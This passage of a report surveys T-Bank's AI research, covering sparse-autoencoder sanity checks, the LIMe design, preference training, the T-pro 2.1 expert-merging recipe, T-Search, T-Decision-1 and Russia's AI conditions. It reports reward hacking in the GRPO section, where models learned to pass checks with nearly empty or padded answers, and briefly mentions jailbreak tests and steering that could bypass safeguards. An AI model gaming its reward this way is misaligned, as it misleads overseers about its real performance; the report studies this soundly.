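In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, who are outside the laboratory, asked the more basic question of whether trained autoencoders do better than ones with parts fixed at, or held close to, random values.

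They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four designs achieved 71% explained variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, found 43%. On a real model, the partly random autoencoders did almost as well as the trained ones:

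| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding specific concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This weakens the case for KronSAE, because explained variance and automatic interpretability are two of its main measures. The evidence for its lower absorption and computational savings is less affected. Feature tracing mostly used JumpReLU autoencoders, one of the designs that found few true features. But one of the three baselines was not very random, because its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which left considerable room to learn.

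The laboratory does not appear to have replied directly, but the June paper by Gerasimov and colleagues bears on the dispute. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an old and small model, each from a different random start. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The features that nearly always returned accounted for most of the reconstruction of the model's activations. Features that almost never returned more often represented surface details such as word fragments, although as a group they occupied a similar region in each run.

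Korznikov and colleagues had observed that directions stay near their random starting points during training. If that were generally true, features would not recur across different starts. Both findings may be right, since the two groups studied different models and Korznikov and colleagues used much larger dictionaries. The laboratory's result is good evidence that many TopK features reflect something stable in GPT-2. It doesn't prove that these features are the concepts the model uses, or that their descriptions are correct.

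### LIMe

*You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIMe, a change to the design of language models that has little to do with alignment. In a standard model, attention in each layer works from the output of the previous layer. LIMe lets it draw on stored information from all earlier layers, mixed using learned weights. In models with about a billion parameters, LIMe converged 15.3% faster, measured in computation. The speedup fell to 8.9% with grouped-query attention, a common memory-saving design. LIMe averaged 54.2 on seven language tests, compared with 50.3 for the standard design, and the team called such gains modest. Its largest advantage was on artificial arithmetic problems with six numbers, where it got 71.6% right, compared with 41.3% for the standard design.

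### Response quality and safety

In the alignment papers, success mostly means that GPT-4 prefers the model's answers. The comparison of eight methods tested response quality on general instructions, summaries and mathematics. The 2024 paper on reference models has more to do with safety, since its dialogue data contains choices based on both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 also scored the 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers to 150 provocative prompts, and TR-DPO at its better settings beat DPO on harmlessness, coherence, correctness and helpfulness. The team also tested resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

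Interpretability bears more directly on human control because it could let developers see and change what a model is doing. Laptev and colleagues present steering as a way to prevent harmful or biased output, and warn that others could use it to bypass safeguards, but they tested it on topics such as physics, religion and weddings, not on dangerous behaviour. None of the main experiments in these papers tests whether a model accepts correction, conceals its aims or remains under human oversight, although human control was one of Omut AI's stated goals.

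## The company's own models and the conditions for AI research in Russia

T-Bank's most heavily used language model handles half the requests on its internal AI platform. It is adapted from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models (anyone can download and run them) from the Chinese company Alibaba. The laboratory's researchers almost certainly did not build it, since the company credits it to the AI Centre and its senior author is Anatoly Potapov, not Daniil Gavrilov.

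### Replacing many models with one

Rules on where data may be kept stop many companies from sending requests to an outside AI service, so T-Bank runs language models on its own GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* how this became wasteful. Each team chose its own model and new models arrived every quarter, but the bank could not switch off the old ones because applications depended on them. It had to split a fixed stock of GPUs among more and more models.

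To move everyone to one model, the team first had to find out where a candidate would fall short. Three reviewers labelled the main fault in each of 2,500 faulty responses from the platform, which serves more than 200 internal applications. Failures to follow instructions made up 37.9%, mostly wrong formats. Misclassified items made up 36.0% and gaps in knowledge 19.0%. The team chose three weaknesses to work on:

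- Instruction following, where a program can often check whether the answer obeyed.
- Function calling, in which the model asks other software to do something. About 12% of requests involve it. The models usually picked the right function but filled in its Russian details wrongly.
- The company's own mix of tasks, which differs from public training data.

Classification caused nearly as many failures as instruction following, but the team did not create a separate expert for it because they saw no clean way to reward it.

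Training started from Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, with a vocabulary adapted to Russian. One round of training on example answers covered all the skills. The team then made three copies and trained each with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

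where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the group's mean reward and standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely. Each copy found a way to earn reward without doing the task well, a problem called reward hacking, and each needed a different remedy.

| Expert | Training material | Shortcut it found | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | About 80% public Russian instructions, 20% company requests | Longer answers | A length penalty and a stronger pull towards the starting model |
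| Instruction following | 26,000 examples built from 43,000 checkable rules | Nearly empty answers that passed the checks | A penalty for answers of below-average quality |
| Function calling | 1.5 million synthetic examples, mostly English | Calling a function when in doubt | Examples where no function fits |

Finally, the team merged the experts' parameters. Simple averaging would move in a straight line between two models, whereas the method it used, SLERP, follows an arc:

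$$\theta = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of parameters, $\Omega$ is the angle between them and $t$ sets how far the result lies towards $\theta_B$. Merging the instruction and function experts first, then adding the general one, gave a score of 69.0 on the company's own tasks, compared with 66.0 and 65.1 for the other two orders.

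### Why joint training lost

The obvious alternative, training one model on all three rewards at once, made the rewards interfere with one another in tests with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on instructions and functions together raised the instruction score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the English function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the general reward restored the function-calling score but lowered the instruction score to 0.687, below its original 0.731.

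The case against joint training is weaker at full size. The jointly trained model scored slightly higher than the merged one on company tasks (70.3 against 69.6) but lower on Russian function calling (60.9 against 66.0). A joint run that started from the general expert roughly matched the merged model overall, with 1.7 times the training budget. So joint training can work, but it takes more training, and the team would have to find the right balance again whenever it added a skill. With merging, the team can train one more expert and search for new merging weights.

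### Results and limits

The merged model is called T-pro 2.1. The table compares it with a Qwen3 model about seven times larger, with the Qwen3-32B model it is based on, and with T-pro 2.0, the company's previous adaptation of the same base. All four answered without step-by-step reasoning, which the company avoids in production because it is slow and expensive.

| Test | T-pro 2.1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-32B | T-pro 2.0 |
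|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company tasks | 69.6 | 65.8 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| Company instructions | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Company function calls | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Search in company documents | 0.557 | 0.669 | 0.478 | 0.447 |
| Long Russian conversations | 34.1 | 46.2 | 29.3 | 27.8 |
| Difficult Russian user queries | 80.7 | 85.1 | 52.0 | 76.4 |

T-pro 2.1 beats the much larger model on the three skills the team trained, but loses where memory and breadth of knowledge matter more. As the last column shows, T-pro 2.0, a version of Qwen3-32B adapted to Russian, did worse than the unmodified model on five of the six tests, including every test built from the bank's own requests.

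Six months after its introduction, T-pro 2.1 was handling 116 million requests a month. It cost 2.8 to 3.9 times less per token (a word or piece of a word) than Qwen3-235B. Services that had used the platform's largest models cut their costs by up to four to nine times. These serving costs exclude training. The model runs as 16 to 48 copies, each on a single GPU, which is little hardware for half of a large bank's internal traffic.

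Tsymboi and colleagues admit several limits. All the evidence comes from one company, one family of models and two languages. Language models judged the open-ended answers, and although a redesigned procedure brought their judgments much closer to those of human reviewers, another company would need to recalibrate these judges. A few teams went back to their old models because they needed agents more capable than a 32-billion-parameter model can support. The researchers also warn that software should check the model's function calls before carrying them out.

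The company released a version trained without internal data. It scored 66.8 on company tasks, and its scores on other tasks were close to the internal version's. This is good evidence that most of the gain came from the training recipe rather than private data.

### T-pro 2.0, T-Search and T-Decision-1

| Model | Date | Parameters | Base | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro 2.0 | 2025 | 32 billion | Qwen3-32B | Apache 2.0 |
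| T-Search | July 2026 | 35 billion, about 3 billion active at a time | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Apache 2.0 |
| T-Decision-1 | December 2026 | Five sizes, 0.8 to 27 billion | Qwen3.8 (27-billion version) | Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 allows free commercial use. Qwen3 splits many Russian words into several tokens, which makes Russian text slower and more expensive to process. In *T-pro 2.0*, Stoianov, Taranets and colleagues (2025) first swapped 34,000 rarely used tokens for Cyrillic ones, which raised the share of Russian words needing at most two tokens from 38% to 60%. They then trained the model on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, and finished with DPO, the preference method that the laboratory also studied. They also used a small model to draft several tokens at a time for the main one to check, which made answers about 1.85 times faster.

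T-Search searches a collection of documents over several rounds and returns the ten most useful passages, which another model can use to write an answer. T-Tech's release post *T-Search* (24 July 2026) reports that the model found 56.0% of the passages needed to answer a question, compared with 41.5% for the Qwen model it is based on. Combining three runs raised this to 61.3%. In training, the developers rewarded only the share of needed passages found, because rewarding precision taught the model to search less and stop early. As with T-pro 2.1, they trained separate experts, this time for English and Russian, and merged them. They trained T-Search inside the company's own search software, and its quality may differ elsewhere. T-Tech noticed no difference from the base model on general tests.

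T-Decision-1 picks one option from a list and estimates the probability that its choice is right. A bank could use it to route a complaint about a double charge and pass the case to an employee if the probability falls below a chosen threshold. According to CNews' *Группа «Т-Технологии» представила открытые ИИ-модели нового класса T-Decision-1* (2026), this cuts running costs by a factor of two to five at similar quality. Kommersant's *«Т-Технологии» выложили в открытый доступ экономные модели* (2026) gives the 27-billion-parameter version 74.3 points out of 100 on Russian tasks, against 64.3 for its Qwen base. The 9-billion-parameter version beat Copernicus-57B, the strongest outside model in the comparison, by only 0.36 points. The developers chose the test sets themselves and acknowledge that a different choice could change the ranking.

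### Who built them

The September paper has 14 authors. Nine of them also wrote the T-pro 2.0 paper, according to Pavel Gein's ACL Anthology author page: Mikhail Gashkov, Pavel Gein, Ramil Latypov, Aleksandr Medvedev, Anatoly Potapov, Dmitrii Stoianov, Danil Taranets, Olga Tsymboi and Viktor Zelenkovskiy. The other five are Gleb Alektorov, Arthur Babkin, Daniil Dryabin, Aleksandr Fida and Nikita Gulyakov. All 14 list only T-Tech as their affiliation, but the bank's October announcement, as reported by CNews, attributed the model to researchers at the AI Centre.

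The T-pro 2.0 paper also credits Potapov with administration and supervision, Gein and German Abramov with the training software, and Stoianov, Tsymboi, Taranets, Latypov and two others with the post-training. This supports the directory entry that calls Potapov head of the LLM project, and it is better evidence than the entry.

Gavrilov, Balagansky, Shaposhnikov, Gorbatovski and Aksenov appear on neither list. Neither paper cites the laboratory's work on DPO, though both teams worked on training with preferences. The one clear link is Turbo Alignment, the shared code library, which Stoianov and colleagues cite. The two groups therefore seem to share tools but have separate staff and research programmes. This division is not visible on T-Tech's Hugging Face account, which presents product development and scientific research as the work of one team.

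Gavrilov may have had some influence on these models, since author lists can omit people who gave advice or managed budgets, but nothing published shows that he did. The company announced T-Search and T-Decision-1 without naming a research team, so who worked on them is unconfirmed.

### Sanctions, chips and people

The European Union froze the bank's assets in its tenth sanctions package, on 25 February 2023, and the US Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on 20 July 2023. The laboratory published its best-known reinforcement learning papers the same year. Sanctions make it hard for the bank to buy from or pay Western companies, but it still has access to open-weight models. The laboratory's alignment and interpretability papers used American models from Meta and Google, and the AI Centre builds on Chinese ones.

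Chips are harder to get. In a securities filing of 31 August 2022, Nvidia said that the US government now required a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, and that it did not sell to customers in Russia. Stoianov and colleagues nevertheless ran their public demonstration on two H100s. They do not say where the chips were or who owned them, and may have rented them abroad. Any large company can have trouble with a limited stock of GPUs, so the September paper does not prove a shortage caused by sanctions. But a shortage would make efficiency more valuable, and much of the group's published work in 2026 is about doing the same job with less computation.

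The best-known official figure on emigration covers the whole IT industry. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about a tenth of IT companies' staff had left Russia that year and not returned, and that around 100,000 specialists were abroad. No comparable figure exists for the laboratory. Kurenkov and Nikulin, whose departures can be traced with some confidence, went to AIRI rather than to a foreign employer.

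International conferences still accept the group's papers. The T-pro 2.0 paper appeared at EACL, the European computational linguistics conference, held in Rabat in 2026. The September paper appeared in the industry track of EMNLP, another leading language-processing conference. Sber, a state-controlled bank under heavier sanctions, had a paper on its GigaChat models at a conference in Vienna in 2025. A published paper doesn't show whether its authors could travel to present it.

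President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. One of its principles is technological sovereignty, which means being sufficiently self-reliant in AI, partly by preferring domestic technology. Data rules seem to put at least as much practical pressure on companies. CNews' *Группа «Т-Технологии» представила открытую модель T-Search для многошагового поиска для бизнеса* (2026) presents running a model locally as a way to comply with personal-data law and bans on moving sensitive data to an outside cloud. A company can also meet those requirements by running a Chinese model on its own computers.

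### Sber, Yandex and AIRI

Comparable staff numbers are hard to find, but author lists give a rough idea of team size. Sber's GigaChat paper has 33 authors, and the T-pro 2.0 paper has 15. Sber and Yandex, Russia's largest search company, also train large models from scratch, which T-Bank does not. AIRI is more like T-Bank's laboratory, since it mainly produces research papers.

The others have also had more visible leaders. The mathematician Ivan Oseledets became AIRI's director in 2023. In 2024, Artem Babenko headed Yandex Research, Yandex's academic group, and Andrey Belevtsev was Sber's senior vice president for technology development. These titles predate the 2026 models and may have changed, but since 2024 T-Technologies has published nothing as clear about its own laboratory.

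### Building from scratch or adapting

Sber argues that Russia should train its own models from scratch, and Yandex has also chosen to do this. T-Bank's AI Centre has chosen to adapt foreign models instead, and other Russian companies also rely on them. In November 2026 MWS Cloud, part of the telecoms group MTS, added the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to its catalogue, according to CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026).

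Adapting an existing model takes far less training than building one from scratch. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 900 times the 40 billion that the T-pro 2.0 team added in its main training stage. Stoianov and colleagues conclude that careful adaptation is practical for languages with limited resources. A model built from scratch can be designed to need less computation to run, but an adapted model can get the same benefit from its base. Yandex's Alice AI Foundation LLM, released in September 2026 under Apache 2.0, has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, and T-Search gets the same kind of saving from its Qwen base.

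The two sides mean different things by control. A downloaded model runs on the bank's own computers, so no data leaves and Alibaba cannot switch it off. That is most of the control a bank needs for its daily work. But the bank did not choose the original training data, cannot fully inspect what the model learned from it, and has no guarantee that the next Qwen will be open. It also depends on much more than the base model. For T-pro 2.1, a larger Qwen model wrote training answers, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 drafted reference answers for the tests, and DeepSeek-V3 served as judge. Training a model from scratch removes much of this dependence but still requires foreign chips.

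The evidence on quality is mixed. T-pro 2.0 scored 0.541 on a set of Russian olympiad mathematics problems, far above Sber's GigaChat 2 Max at 0.142 and YandexGPT 5 Pro at 0.130. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the model it is built on, scored 0.529 unmodified, so nearly all of that lead came from the base model. Some of the lead also reflects step-by-step reasoning, since GPT-4o, which lacks it, scored only 0.106. On MERA, a broad test of Russian, GigaChat 2 Max scored slightly higher than T-pro 2.0, at 0.67 against 0.66.

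Those comparisons date from 2025, and Yandex has since narrowed the gap. Yandex says, according to CNews, that its new model ties with Qwen3.5-35B on olympiad mathematics and beats the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash on factual knowledge, especially facts that interest Russian speakers. One would expect that last advantage when a company chooses its own training data. But T-Tech had already used a newer Qwen for T-Search in July. A company that adapts foreign models can move to each new release within months, while one that trains from scratch has to keep pace with the whole field. Adaptation looks like the better choice for the bank's internal work as long as strong open models keep appearing, but it is not enough for a state that wants to be safe if they stop.

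The AI Centre's Qwen adaptations do not contradict Gavrilov's case for Russian research, which does not require every model in use to be Russian. They also come from a different team with a different job. The reference to Russian sovereign AI in T-Bank's July 2024 announcement of Omut AI comes from Evgeny Ivashkevich, rector of Central University, whom T-Bank quoted on what students would help to create.
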